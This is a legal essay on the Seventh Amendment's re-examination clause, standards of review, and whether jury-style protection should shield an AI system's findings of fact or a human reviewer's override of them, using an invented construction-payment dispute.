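# Jury Findings, the Re-examination Clause and Human Sign-off on AI Decisions

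## Findings of fact, standards of review and the two meanings of the comparison

The Seventh Amendment to the United States Constitution, in force since 1791, preserves the right to a jury in federal civil suits of the kind that common-law courts used to hear. Its second half, the re-examination clause, provides that "no fact tried by a jury, shall be otherwise re-examined" in a federal court "than according to the rules of the common law." Those rules give judges some ways to undo a verdict, but according to *Seventh Amendment Civil Trial Rights*, a chapter of the annotated Constitution, the amendment limits when courts may overturn a jury's findings of fact. A judge usually has to accept the verdict even if he or she would have believed a different witness.

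A finding of fact is a decision about what happened or what is true, such as that a light was red or a signature was forged. Software now makes findings like these, and people act on them. When somebody disagrees with one, the institution using the software needs a rule about whose view wins. An obvious option is to copy the protection given to a jury's findings, which keeps them safe from a more powerful official who disagrees. Whether that is a good choice depends first on whose finding would be protected.

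Government agencies already use AI in benefits, health care, law enforcement and hiring. In the latest federal inventory, which covers 2025, they reported 3,611 uses and designated 445 of them high-impact, according to White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) figures cited in Caputo's *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the high-impact share at 12.3%. The Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 of the high-impact uses, nearly half, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The inventory excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, as FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* notes.

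OMB treats a use as high-impact when the AI's output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on, among other things, someone's rights, job, benefits or safety. The count of 445 high-impact uses is therefore a poor measure of automated findings. It includes a voice bot for a Veterans Affairs call center, which probably makes no findings of fact that anyone would want to contest. It also omits 110 uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact but agencies decided were not, in many cases because the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that this was an "extremely narrow" definition.

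Some hiring software can be left out of the count of high-impact uses. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026), the federal personnel director, advised agencies that software that reads applicants' papers to check veteran status typically falls outside the high-impact category, provided that an official reviews the whole package and justifies the decision from the papers themselves. The software has still made a finding of fact about the applicant, even if an official then reviews the papers. The inventory also gives little information about how an applicant would challenge a high-impact decision. In *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register built from OMB's data, 16 of the 445 entries list an established appeal process and 317 have no answer to the question, which may mean only that nobody filled in the field.

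### Fact, law and a $90,000 dispute

Take an invented case. A contractor finishes a house and claims $90,000 in final payment. The owner refuses to pay because, he says, the waterproofing on the basement walls was defective. Nobody testifies. The two sides upload the contract, the site diary, photographs, emails and a report from an expert on each side, and an AI system reads all of it and finds that the waterproofing was defective. (The American Arbitration Association has offered an AI arbitrator for documents-only construction disputes since late 2025, so the case is not far-fetched.)

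The owner's expert reported gaps in the waterproof membrane. The contractor's expert reported that the membrane was sound and that water got in only after the owner's gardener dug a trench against the wall. A human reviewer now reads the same file and believes the contractor's expert.

Whether the membrane had gaps is a question of fact. It is a question of law whether the contract lets an owner withhold the whole final payment over a defect or only the cost of repair, and examining the photographs won't answer it. Deciding whether gaps of a certain size made this work "defective", as the contract uses the word, falls between the two because it applies the law to the facts. The AI's finding involves a little of this, but for simplicity we can read it as the factual claim that the membrane had gaps and let water through.

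Lawyers argue over how to classify a question because the classification determines who has the last word. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* (2026), a Salvadoran asylum seeker testified that a hitman had been after him since 2016 and had shot two of his half-brothers, and that men threatened him each time he moved. The immigration judge believed him but ruled that this did not amount to persecution. The parties disputed neither the facts nor the legal test, under which death threats count as past persecution only if they are menacing enough to cause significant actual suffering or harm. They disagreed about whether these threats met the test, and the appeals courts had split on whether to decide that kind of question for themselves. The justices unanimously ruled against the man and his family, holding that appeals courts must give the answer to that question the same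 deference as the underlying findings of fact.

### Why the first fact-finder's view counts

The standard defense of deferring to whoever heard the evidence first comes from *Anderson v City of Bessemer City, North Carolina*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision (opinion reproduced on FindLaw). A woman had applied for a city job. The trial judge found that she was the most qualified candidate, that the men on the hiring committee were biased against hiring a woman, and that she did not get the job because of her sex. The court of appeals read the same record, came to a different view and reversed. The Supreme Court restored the trial judge's finding.

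It gave three reasons. A trial judge sees the witnesses and can assess whether they are telling the truth. A trial judge also gets better at deciding facts by doing it throughout a career. And if appeal judges repeated the work, they would use a huge amount of judicial time and add very little accuracy.

The first of these reasons does not apply in the waterproofing case, since neither the AI system nor the reviewer saw a witness. But the federal rule on judges' findings, reproduced in Justia's *Rule 52*, protects findings "whether based on oral or other evidence", so an appeal court may not simply substitute its own view even when the trial judge worked entirely from documents. The rule also requires appeal courts to give due regard to the trial judge's chance to judge witnesses' credibility, and *Anderson* called for even greater deference to findings based on credibility. Findings made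 from documents do not get that extra deference, so the case for deferring to them depends on the other two reasons, the first fact-finder's expertise and the resources a second review would take. Those reasons hold only if the first fact-finder is at least about as good as the reviewer and a second review takes a lot of resources for what it yields, and neither is always true of AI systems and people.

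The right level of deference may also depend on the stakes. Zobrosky argued in an *Indiana Law Journal* note that the deference in *Anderson* works well for most cases but is inadequate for constitutional ones.

### The standards of review

A standard of review determines how wrong a finding must be before a reviewer may set it aside. American law has several, which the table lists from the one that gives a reviewer the most freedom to the one that gives the least.

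| Standard | Where it usually applies | What it lets a reviewer do |
|---|---|---|
| De novo | Questions of law; facts, where a statute or contract provides for a fresh decision | Decide the question afresh and give the first answer no weight |
| Clear error | Findings by a trial judge sitting without a jury | Set the finding aside if the whole record leaves a firm conviction that it is a mistake |
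| Substantial evidence | Findings by government agencies | Set the finding aside only if no reasonable fact-finder could have made it on that record |
| Jury-verdict test | Findings by a jury | Rule for the losing side only if no reasonable jury could have found as this one did; a trial judge may also, on wider grounds, order a new trial before another jury |
| Grounds for setting aside an award | Decisions by an arbitrator | Set the award aside for corruption, fraud, evident bias, serious procedural misconduct or excess of powers |

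Now give the waterproofing file to the reviewer who believes the contractor's expert, and suppose that nothing else is in dispute.

Under de novo review the disagreement is enough. The reviewer finds that the membrane was sound, and the contractor gets the $90,000.

Under clear error review, a disagreement between two competent experts about a membrane is not enough to overturn the AI's finding. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Amadeo v. Zant* (1988) that where the evidence permits two views, a fact-finder's choice between them cannot be clearly erroneous. The AI's finding therefore stands, and the contractor goes unpaid. If the reviewer noticed that the photographs behind the owner's report showed a different house, however, that error could produce the "definite and firm" conviction that the standard requires.

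Under the substantial-evidence standard, the reviewer asks whether a reasonable person could accept the evidence as adequate, rather than whether the reviewer is personally convinced. The amount of evidence needed is modest. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated in *Urias-Orellana* that it means "more than a mere scintilla". The owner's expert report would be enough. In principle, even a reviewer who felt sure that the expert had been careless would have to uphold the finding, provided that a reasonable person could have trusted the report. If the report rested only on photographs of the wrong house, the finding would probably still be overturned.

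If a jury had made the finding, a judge asked to rule for the contractor as a matter of law would view the evidence in the light most favorable to the owner and would not choose between the experts, so the owner would keep the verdict. If the verdict seems to go against the clear weight of the evidence, the trial judge may order a new trial, which would put the case before a second jury without yet awarding the contractor any money. But the judge may not replace the jury's answer with a finding that the membrane was sound.

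An arbitral award is the hardest to overturn. Section 10 of the Federal Arbitration Act lists the grounds for doing so, and factual error is not among them. Even the photographs of the wrong house would not normally help the contractor. The contractor would need to show, for instance, that the arbitrator had a hidden stake in the owner's business or had refused to look at their expert report. This is the clearest example of narrow review, in which a finding stands unless someone proves a listed serious fault, even if the reviewer would have decided otherwise.

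In a close dispute, the main divide is between de novo review and the other four standards, all of which leave the AI's finding in place. The differences among those four matter mainly when the error is gross, because three of them offer a way to correct it and the rules on arbitral awards mostly do not. Caputo similarly observes that when courts review the substance of agency decisions at all, they often ask whether a decision was plausible rather than correct. An institution's choice of standard for its AI system therefore determines which of the system's errors it will tolerate.

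### Whose finding gets the protection

The discussion so far has assumed that the AI system finds the facts first and a person reviews them. Copying the jury's protection would then mean shielding the model's finding from human reviewers, as a jury's finding is shielded from a judge. The reviewer who believes the contractor's expert would have to let the finding stand, and the contractor would lose $90,000 on a reading of the file that no person has endorsed. Such a rule would be justified only if the model finds facts better than its reviewers, or nearly as well for far less money, so that overrides on balance make results worse.

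The comparison can also put the human reviewer in the jury's place and the deployer, meaning the company or agency that runs the system, in the judge's. Suppose the reviewer has authority to override the model and does so, finding that the membrane was sound. A deployer that dislikes this finding could run the file through the model again and treat the new output as final, pass the file from one reviewer to the next until somebody agreed with the model, or mark the first reviewer down for overriding too often. Here the jury's protection would shield the reviewer's finding from the deployer and its model.

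The two proposals share a name, but one gives a reviewer who disagrees with the model almost no power, while the other makes that reviewer's disagreement very hard to undo. Somebody could consistently reject the first and accept the second. An argument for one doesn't support the other and may well count against it, because the more reliable the model is, the weaker the case for protecting a person who overrides it.

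They are also hard to tell apart in practice, because a person's name on a decision does not show who made the finding. *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence for Federal Judges* (Baker, Hobart and Mittelsteadt, 2023) tells judges to ask whether an algorithm, a human or both together made a decision. Kupor advised agencies that an AI output may be the principal basis for a decision "even where a human formally approves the result".

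Courts faced a version of this problem long before AI. In *Anderson*, the trial judge had asked the winning side to draft the findings, and the losing side argued that they therefore deserved less deference. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. The judge had let the losing side respond and had then issued findings that differed considerably from the draft, so the Court saw no reason to doubt that they were the judge's own considered conclusions. A reviewer who reads both experts' reports before agreeing with the model might pass a similar test, but one who clicks "approve" on forty files an hour would not. A rule requiring deference to those quick approvals as human findings would in fact require deference to the model's findings.

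## The re-examination clause: what it forbids and what it allows

Eighteenth-century English judges could set aside a jury verdict they thought was wrong, but they could almost never replace it with their own finding of fact. They sent the case to another jury instead. The re-examination clause made that practice binding on federal courts, and most of the case law since has been about how far judges may depart from it.

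### English practice before 1791

Renée Lettow Lerner, a legal historian at George Washington University, describes the English system in the Heritage Foundation's *The Re-examination Clause* (2025). Every trial in the common-law courts had a jury and a single presiding judge. But only the full court could enter judgment, with the three or four judges of King's Bench, Common Pleas or Exchequer sitting together. This gave the loser time to complain between verdict and judgment, though nobody called this an appeal. Jurors' decisions were hard to review because they gave no reasons, and Lerner adds that the judges were glad not to have to decide facts themselves.

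The motion for a new trial was the most powerful complaint. By the mid-seventeenth century a trial judge could certify to the full court that the verdict went against the evidence or against his direction on the law. By the eighteenth century the loser could also rely on the judge's mistakes, such as a wrong instruction to the jury. The trial judge gave his colleagues a detailed report of the evidence, and they became increasingly willing to order a new trial when the evidence was insufficient. Lawyers classified the sufficiency of the evidence as a question of law, although it is close to a question of fact, and that classification mattered a great deal in the twentieth century.

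Judgment notwithstanding the verdict also existed, but it was much narrower than the modern procedure of that name. Only a plaintiff could ask for it, on the ground that the defendant had admitted the claim and raised a legally invalid defense. For example, if a homeowner admits that he has not paid his builder and pleads only that the builder was rude, the builder wins even if the jury finds that he was rude, because rudeness is no defense to a debt. A defendant had a matching remedy, the motion in arrest of judgment, for cases where the plaintiff's allegations gave no right to recover even if they were true. The court did not disagree with the jury about a fact that mattered in either situation.

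A trial judge who was unsure of the law could also take a verdict subject to the full court's later opinion on the legal question. In *Carleton v. Griffin* (1758), which the U.S. Supreme Court discussed in *Baltimore & Carolina Line, Inc. v. Redman* (1935), a jury found for the plaintiff on those terms. The court then decided the legal questions against the plaintiff and directed judgment for the defendant without a second jury.

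Once the court had entered judgment, the loser could only bring a writ of error, a separate lawsuit alleging a mistake that appeared on the formal record. The record usually contained nothing about the evidence, so the writ was of little use to someone who thought the jury had believed the wrong witness.

### From "Law and Fact" to the Seventh Amendment

The Constitution of 1787 seemed to allow much more review than this. Article III gives the Supreme Court "appellate Jurisdiction, both as to Law and Fact". John Dickinson moved to insert those words at the Philadelphia Convention, and the delegates agreed unanimously. One reason was distrust of the state courts. James Madison worried about biased state judges and the "local prejudices" of juries, and said that ordering a new trial "would answer no purpose" because the next jury would be biased too.

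The Anti-Federalists, who opposed ratification, saw the same words as a threat to juries. One, writing as Brutus, thought a civil jury was of little use if federal judges had broad powers to overturn its verdict, and he feared that the Supreme Court would overturn state juries' verdicts as well. In *The Federalist*, as the Supreme Court later recounted in *Capital Traction Co. v. Hof* (1899), Alexander Hamilton answered that Congress could always forbid the re-examination of facts that juries had tried. This offered little reassurance because it made the protection depend on Congress.

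Madison drafted the re-examination clause despite his earlier doubts about juries. On June 8, 1789, he proposed that no fact "triable by jury" should be re-examinable except in ways consistent with the "principles" of the common law. Many state constitutions guaranteed a civil jury, but none had such a clause for him to copy.

A House committee changed "principles" to "rules", which Lerner reads as a move toward more definite restrictions. A judge who invents a new way of correcting juries can usually argue that it respects the principles of the common law, but it is harder to argue that the rules already included it. Madison's "triable by jury" also became "tried by a jury" in the final text, so the clause covers only facts that a jury has decided. (Disputes over whether an agency may find the facts without any jury, as in *SEC v. Jarkesy* in 2024, depend on the amendment's first half.)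 The states ratified the clause without meaningful debate, so judges had to work out its meaning mostly from the text and the old English cases.

### Which common law, and which courts

Joseph Story, a Supreme Court justice hearing cases on circuit in Massachusetts, was the first judge to interpret the clause. In *United States v. Wonson* (1812), the government had lost a civil jury trial in the federal district court. It appealed to the circuit court and asked for a second jury to retry the facts. The request resembled practice in the New England states, where a losing party could appeal from one jury to another until one side had won twice.

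Story refused, holding that the common law in the clause was the common law of England. He could find no English example of an appeal court retrying a case before a jury while the first verdict was still in force. The trial court had to set that verdict aside first for good cause, or a higher court had to do so for an error of law. The ruling was also convenient. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Associate Justice Joseph Story, United States v. Wonson (1812)*, it cleared 130 cases from the very crowded docket Story had taken over.

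Story applied the same reading when he wrote for the Supreme Court in *Parsons v. Bedford* (1830). Merchants in New Orleans had sold tobacco to Eben Fiske and claimed that he was buying it for William Parsons of Boston. A jury agreed and awarded them about $6,400. Louisiana's appeal courts could review a jury's findings, so state law let a party have the testimony written down. The federal trial judge had refused to allow this, and Parsons challenged the refusal in the Supreme Court.

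The Court held that the refusal made no difference, because it could not have used the testimony to correct the jury. Story called the clause "substantial and independent" and more important than the guarantee of a jury trial that comes before it. He wrote that a jury's facts could be re-examined only if the trial court granted a new trial or an appeal court ordered one because of a legal error in the proceedings. If the jury had simply got the facts wrong, Parsons's remedy was to ask the trial court for a new trial, which he had already done without success.

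The clause also protects state jury verdicts when a case reaches a federal court. In 1863 Congress let defendants in certain suits against federal officers move the case to a federal court after losing in a state court, and have everything tried again. A U.S. marshal tried to use the new law after Patrie won a verdict against him in New York, but the Supreme Court held in *Justices v. Murray* (1869) that Congress could not authorize such a retrial. The protection is weaker where someone claims a denial of constitutional rights. Justia's *Appeals From State Courts to the Supreme Court* notes that the Court has often said it is free to review the evidence itself in those cases.

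None of these decisions made verdicts final, although people often describe the clause that way. *Hof* is the clearest example. Charles Hof sued a Washington streetcar company for $300, claiming that its negligence had injured him as a passenger, and he demanded a jury of twelve before a justice of the peace. The law did not require the justice to instruct the jurors, and it did not authorize him to set their verdict aside. The Supreme Court held that this was not a trial by jury in the constitutional sense, so a proper jury in a higher court could try the facts again. The clause therefore protects only verdicts that a judge had the power to set aside. It mainly controls who may replace a finding once a judge has set the verdict aside, which is usually another jury.

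### Slocum, and the way around it

A second trial takes time and money, and sometimes the first has already shown that one side has no case. In the late nineteenth century, states began to let judges skip the second trial by setting aside the verdict and entering judgment for the other side. This was called judgment notwithstanding the verdict, although it went well beyond the English procedure of that name. The Supreme Court had to decide whether federal courts could do the same.

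*Lillian Slocum v. New York Life Insurance Company* (1913) tested the clause in the Supreme Court. Alexander Slocum had a $20,000 life insurance policy and was short of money when the annual premium fell due. On the last day of the grace period, his wife gave the company's agent a check for $264.20. She took home a form in which her husband would promise to pay the rest, but he was too ill to deal with it and died four days later without signing. A jury awarded his estate $18,224.02. The court of appeals decided that the evidence could not support a finding that the policy was still in force, and ordered judgment for the company.

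The Supreme Court agreed about the evidence and agreed that the trial judge should have told the jury to find for the company. But it held, by five votes to four, that the court of appeals could only order a new trial. Once the verdict was set aside, nobody had determined the facts, and the estate had the same right to a jury as at the beginning. The majority added that, in practice, a new trial would let the estate fill gaps in its evidence or find mistakes in the company's.

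The second reason explains more of the decision than the first. If the estate had offered no new evidence at a second trial, the judge would have had to direct a verdict for the company, and no jury would really have decided anything. Without a new trial, then, the estate would mainly have lost a chance to improve its case. Hughes, dissenting in *Slocum v. New York Life Insurance* with three other justices, thought the clause allowed the court of appeals to enter the judgment the law required, and warned of "far-reaching consequences".

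The Supreme Court avoided *Slocum*'s rule in *Redman*, twenty-two years later. An injured man sued a shipping company for negligence. At the end of the evidence, the company asked the judge to rule in its favor, arguing that the evidence was insufficient. The judge postponed his ruling and took the jury's verdict subject to it. The jury found for the injured man, and the judge then ruled that the evidence was sufficient. The court of appeals found it insufficient but thought *Slocum* required a new trial. The Supreme Court told it to dismiss the claim instead.

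Justice Van Devanter wrote both opinions. The only relevant difference between the two cases was how the trial judge responded, before the jury began deliberating, to the company's request for a directed verdict. The judge in *Slocum* refused the request, while the judge in *Redman* postponed ruling on it. The Court tied this difference to the English practice of reserving a legal question. Because the sufficiency of the evidence counted as a question of law, a judge who had reserved it could later enter judgment either way without, in theory, re-examining any fact.

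There is some doubt about how well the English precedents fit. The Supreme Court listed several decisions from before 1791 showing that courts reserved questions of law and then reversed the result. But the listed cases it described as decided for lack of evidence date from 1853 and 1868. The opinion therefore shows convincingly that the procedure was old, but less convincingly that English judges in 1791 were using it to decide that a jury had too little evidence.

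Rule 50(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure then made the postponement automatic. If a party asks for judgment before the case goes to the jury and the judge denies the request or does not rule on it, the rule treats the judge as having reserved the question. The party can renew the request after the verdict. Lawyers now call the result judgment as a matter of law, and since *Neely v. Martin K. Eby Construction Co.* (1967) appeal courts have been able to enter it too. The Congressional Research Service's *The Right to a Jury Trial in Civil Cases Part 5* (2022) describes *Slocum* as "limited, if not completely undermined". Under what remains of *Slocum*, a party who did not ask for judgment before the jury went out normally cannot get it afterward and can seek only a new trial.

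### Raising and lowering damages

Judges have also looked for ways to correct the amount of a verdict without a second trial. One is remittitur, in which the judge tells a winning plaintiff to accept less money or face a new trial. The reverse is additur, in which the judge denies a plaintiff's request for a new trial if the defendant agrees to pay more.

In *Dimick v. Schiedt* (1935), the Supreme Court allowed judges to order a new trial unless the plaintiff accepts a smaller award, but barred them from ordering one unless the defendant agrees to pay a larger award. A jury had awarded $500 to a plaintiff injured by a car in Massachusetts. The trial judge thought this inadequate and ordered a new trial unless the defendant would pay $1,500. The defendant agreed, which avoided a new trial without requiring the plaintiff's consent.

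The Court found no English authority from before 1791 to support the increase, apart from some old exceptions such as maiming cases, where judges could look at the wound themselves. It treated reductions differently because when a judge cuts $2,000 to $1,500, the jury has in a sense already found the $1,500, which is part of the larger sum. No jury had found that the plaintiff in *Dimick* should get the additional $1,000.

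This distinction is neat but not very strong. A jury that awards $2,000 has not said that $1,500 would be the right figure, and a plaintiff may accept the smaller sum only because a second trial is expensive. The Supreme Court traced remittitur to an 1822 decision in which Story cited no authority for the practice, and conceded that it might have decided differently if the question were new. It left remittitur alone because federal courts had used it for more than a hundred years.

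The plaintiff's choice must be real. In *Hetzel v. Prince William County* (1998), a jury awarded $750,000 to a police officer who had sued her employer. The court of appeals thought this grossly excessive, and the trial court recalculated the award at $50,000. When the officer asked for a new trial instead, the court of appeals ordered the trial judge to enter judgment for the lower amount. The Supreme Court reversed without a dissent, holding that a court that rejects the jury's figure cannot impose its own without offering the plaintiff a new jury trial.

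### Gasperini and Cooper

For a long time appeal courts had very little say over the size of a verdict. In *Sunray Oil Corporation v. G T Allbritton* (1951), the Court of Appeals said that a trial judge could correct an award that was merely too large, but an appeal court could intervene only if the amount was so "monstrous" that it had no support in reason. Appeal courts gradually became more willing to intervene, and the Supreme Court approved the change in *Gasperini v. Center for Humanities* (1996).

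William Gasperini, a journalist, lent 300 photographic slides to a maker of educational videos, which lost them. A jury awarded him $450,000, or $1,500 a slide, and the trial judge let the award stand. The court of appeals applied a New York law under which courts compared awards with those in similar cases, and ordered a new trial unless Gasperini accepted $100,000. The Supreme Court sent the case back so that the trial judge could apply New York's standard first. It also held that an appeals court may review a trial judge's refusal to order a new trial, but only for abuse of discretion.

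Justice Ginsburg's majority opinion treated this kind of review as "necessary and proper to the fair administration of justice" and did not rely on a close match with English practice. Justice Scalia, dissenting with Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justice Thomas, went through the eighteenth-century sources and concluded that the clause forbade it. The strongest historical point for Scalia's side is that an English writ of error could not be used to challenge a refusal to grant a new trial. In the majority's favor, most of the English judges who ruled on new trials had not heard the witnesses and relied on a colleague's report, much as appeal judges rely on a transcript. The comparison isn't exact, because those judges belonged to the same court as the trial judge.

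*Gasperini* changed who may send a case to a second jury, but it did not let appeal judges find the damages themselves. *Cooper Industries v. Leatherman Tool Group* (2001) went further for punitive damages, which punish the defendant rather than compensate anyone. A toolmaker had used pictures of a modified Leatherman pocket tool to advertise a competing product, and a jury awarded Leatherman $50,000 in compensation and $4.5 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held that appeal courts must decide de novo whether a punitive award is unconstitutionally large. In the majority's view, the clause allowed this because a punitive award expresses moral condemnation and so, unlike the measure of an injury, is not a "fact" that the jury has "tried".

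As in *Redman*, the Court left the clause's protection of facts untouched and classified the disputed question as something other than fact.

### Today's tests in the $90,000 dispute

Suppose the contractor and the owner take their waterproofing dispute to a federal jury, and both experts testify. The jury finds that the membrane had gaps and that the owner owes nothing. The trial judge believed the contractor's expert, but the contractor cannot get judgment as a matter of law, because a reasonable jury could have believed the owner's expert.

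A new trial is easier to get because, when deciding whether to grant one, the judge in most federal courts may weigh the evidence, including the witnesses' credibility, and need not view it in the owner's favor. The judge may also order a new trial if the first was unfair for another reason, such as a wrong instruction or juror misconduct.

When two competent experts disagree, the verdict is not normally against the clear weight of the evidence. But suppose the owner's expert admitted under questioning that he had looked at one of the four walls, by flashlight, and the gardener testified that the basement was dry until he dug his trench. A judge could then reasonably order a new trial, though the second jury could find for the owner again.

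If the owner's only evidence was a set of photographs of a different house, no reasonable jury could use it to find gaps in this membrane. The judge could then award the contractor the $90,000 without a second trial, provided the contractor's lawyer had asked for judgment before the jury went out. If the lawyer hadn't, the contractor would probably have to persuade the judge to order a new trial, even though the evidence was just as worthless.

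The judge can review the amount of damages separately. Suppose the owner also claims for water damage to the basement, and the jury awards him $60,000 when the evidence supports at most $40,000. The judge can let him choose between $40,000 and a new trial. If the jury awards him an absurdly low $5,000, the judge can order a new trial but cannot make him accept $20,000 instead, even if the contractor agrees to pay it.

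### Has modern practice emptied the clause?

Complaints that judges were weakening the Seventh Amendment date back to at least 1943. That year, in *Galloway v. United States*, a dispute over a lapsed war risk insurance policy, the Supreme Court upheld a trial judge's directed verdict for the government. Justice Black, dissenting with two colleagues, wrote that a "gradual process of judicial erosion" had worn away much of the amendment's guarantee over 150 years.

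Suja Thomas, a law professor, argued more specifically in a 2003 article in the *Ohio State Law Journal* that remittitur violates the clause. *Dimick* helps her argument a good deal, because the Court admitted there that it could find no reasoned English decision supporting the practice. Lerner notes that English courts had an informal version, in which the full court threatened a new trial and the plaintiff often accepted a smaller award. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a rule of the common law. Remittitur has a fair claim to be one if it is enough that English judges regularly used it, but Thomas has the stronger argument if they also had to be prepared to defend it in a reasoned decision.

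Lerner is less critical of *Redman* and Rule 50(b), calling them a "skillful solution" to the problem that the strict historical test had created. But she sees a trend toward more judicial control of verdicts, especially by appeal courts, and thinks *Gasperini* may signal that the historical test is weakening. She says some courts now seem to care more about efficiency and accuracy than about what English judges did in 1791.

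*Redman* is probably a larger departure than remittitur, which at least lets the plaintiff choose another jury. Under Rule 50(b), a judge can end a case against the party who won the verdict, without the second trial that *Slocum* required. But judges can use that power only where the evidence leaves nothing for a reasonable jury to decide. Where witnesses conflict and either could be telling the truth, a federal judge still cannot substitute a different finding for the jury's, and *Hetzel* shows that the Court will enforce the rule on damages without much hesitation.

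The decline in jury trials has probably reduced the clause's reach more than any of these decisions. According to the Congressional Research Service, juries resolved 5.5% of federal civil cases in 1962 and less than 1% in 2013. It reports that some people blame caps on damages and mandatory arbitration for the decline. A case that settles or goes to arbitration produces no jury verdict for the clause to protect.

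## Conclusive and provisional findings: does the clause reach a model's finding?

The re-examination clause does not protect an AI system's finding, because it covers only a "fact tried by a jury". A legislature could not change this by calling the model a jury, since even the twelve human jurors in *Hof* did not count as one. The clause also does not protect the finding of a human reviewer who overrides the model. If the deployer in the waterproofing dispute rejects the reviewer's finding that the membrane was sound, it has not re-examined a fact tried by a jury.

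This protection for an automated finding would therefore have to come from a statute, a regulation or a contract. A federal statute that provided it might violate the first half of the Seventh Amendment, which preserves the right to a jury. Where a party has that right, Congress cannot let anyone but the jury make the final decision on the facts. It can let someone else make findings first, and the Supreme Court has spent more than a century deciding how much weight those findings may carry.

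### Findings that a jury may reject

The Hepburn Act of 1906 let the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads, order a railroad to pay damages to customers it had overcharged. Customers still had to sue to get the money. At trial, the Commission's report was prima facie evidence, meaning it was enough to establish the facts unless the railroad rebutted it. In *Meeker v. Lehigh Valley R. Co.* (1915), the railroad argued that this interfered with its right to a jury. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because the railroad could still contest every issue and the jury still decided every question of fact.

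In a later case, the defendant contested one of the Commission's orders by arguing that the Commission had calculated the damages by a faulty method. Its evidence was a table of figures and testimony comparing them with the figures in the Commission's findings. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this evidence could overcome the findings, and that the judge should have told the jurors specifically that the plaintiffs could not recover if the Commission had used that method.

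In *Ex parte Peterson* (1920), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same idea to a person working for the trial court. The receiver of a coal company sued a customer for $21,014.43 and attached an account of 298 items. The customer replied with 402 items, arising from 123 deliveries. Judge Augustus Hand doubted that a jury could make sense of the accounts unaided. Over the receiver's objection, he appointed an auditor to hear the witnesses, separate the agreed items from the disputed ones and give an opinion on each dispute.

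Justice Brandeis, writing for the majority, admitted that no English court had used an auditor in this way alongside a jury. Massachusetts had apparently invented the practice in 1818. He did not think the lack of an English precedent mattered, because the amendment allows new procedures as long as the jury keeps the "ultimate determination of issues of fact". The test for re-examining a verdict is much stricter, and in *Dimick* the lack of a precedent was enough to stop judges from raising damages. A new method of finding facts is therefore far more likely to survive if it comes before the jury's verdict than after.

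*Peterson* also limited the auditor's role. The auditor's report could be at most prima facie evidence, the judge could reject it, and both sides could call and cross-examine witnesses as if it did not exist. A federal court could not force the parties to accept a referee with power to decide the facts. An early federal judge, whose opinion appears in the University of Chicago Press's *Amendment VII*, had looked for authority to send long accounts to referees. He said he wished to find it because the practice was convenient, but he found none.

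Three justices dissented in *Peterson*. Courts in Maine and New Hampshire had already upheld similar laws, while courts in Rhode Island and Vermont had not. The objection is understandable, because if the receiver could not afford to go through 700 items again in front of a jury, the auditor's opinion would probably have decided the case.

### Jarkesy and the carriers

The Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), where no jury would hear the case afterward. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could accuse someone of securities fraud, hear the case itself, impose a civil penalty, and collect it by garnishing wages or taking it from tax refunds. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the nature of the remedy mattered most to the Court. The old courts of law, which used juries, handled penalties meant to punish, and the charge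 also closely resembled common-law fraud. Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling could call into question more than 200 statutes that let agencies impose civil penalties.

Some lawyers then read *Jarkesy* as a threat to nearly any agency that found facts before imposing a penalty. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that reading by eight votes to one in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* on June 4, 2026. AT&T and Verizon had sold access to data on their customers' locations. According to news reports, a Missouri sheriff had obtained locations from one service by uploading irrelevant documents instead of a warrant. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided that the carriers had failed to protect the data and ordered penalties of about $57 million against AT&T and $47 million against Verizon.

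A company that receives such an order can pay and ask an appeals court to review it. The court sits without a jury and defers to the FCC's findings of fact. The company can also do nothing, in which case the government must sue within five years to collect the money, and the statute calls for a "trial de novo". Both carriers paid and then argued that the FCC had penalized them without a jury.

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, held that the orders had not obliged the carriers to pay. The FCC could not seize a company's assets, no interest built up on the unpaid sum, and the law barred the FCC from holding an unpaid order against the company in other proceedings. At trial, the majority wrote, it would be "as if the Commission never found any facts at all". The carriers complained that an order damages a company's reputation long before any trial, but the Court answered that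 an indictment or a civil complaint can do the same.

Justice Thomas, dissenting alone, agreed with this account of the law for future cases. He objected that nobody had followed it when the carriers paid. The FCC's orders stated in bold capitals that each company "IS LIABLE" and that payment "shall be made" within thirty days. Several courts had refused to let companies challenge the FCC's legal conclusions in a collection suit, and no carrier had ever had a jury trial in one. Thomas would have let the carriers respond to the orders again with a correct understanding of the law.

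The majority declined to speculate about which court the government might have chosen, partly because the carriers had not made that argument. It also left open whether the carriers could get a refund on the ground that the orders had misled them. Thomas's point about the carriers seems strong, because a company that reads an order to pay within thirty days is unlikely to conclude that it may ignore the order.

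In practice, a finding that the law treats as provisional can settle the matter if the person affected does not know it is provisional or cannot wait for the trial.

### Three imagined statutes

Suppose Congress passes a law on construction disputes in federal court. An AI system reads the waterproofing file and finds that the membrane had gaps, and the contractor demands a jury. The table gives three versions of the law. The last column is inference, because these cases all concerned human fact-finders.

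| Effect of the earlier finding at trial | Human example | Imagined AI statute | Would it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | FCC penalty order | Nobody may sue until the AI system has made a finding, but the jury never hears about it | Probably |
| Prima facie evidence | Railroad commission's report; auditor's report | The jury receives the AI finding as enough to prove the gaps unless the contractor rebuts it | Probably, if the contractor can properly contest it |
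| Binding | SEC fraud penalty | The AI finding settles that there were gaps, and the jury decides only how much the owner may withhold | No |

The version with no effect at trial resembles the letter that a worker must get from a federal agency before bringing some discrimination suits. The U.S. Supreme Court compared the FCC's orders to the same letter. That version would be harder to defend if the contractor had to pay interest or lost public contracts for ignoring the finding.

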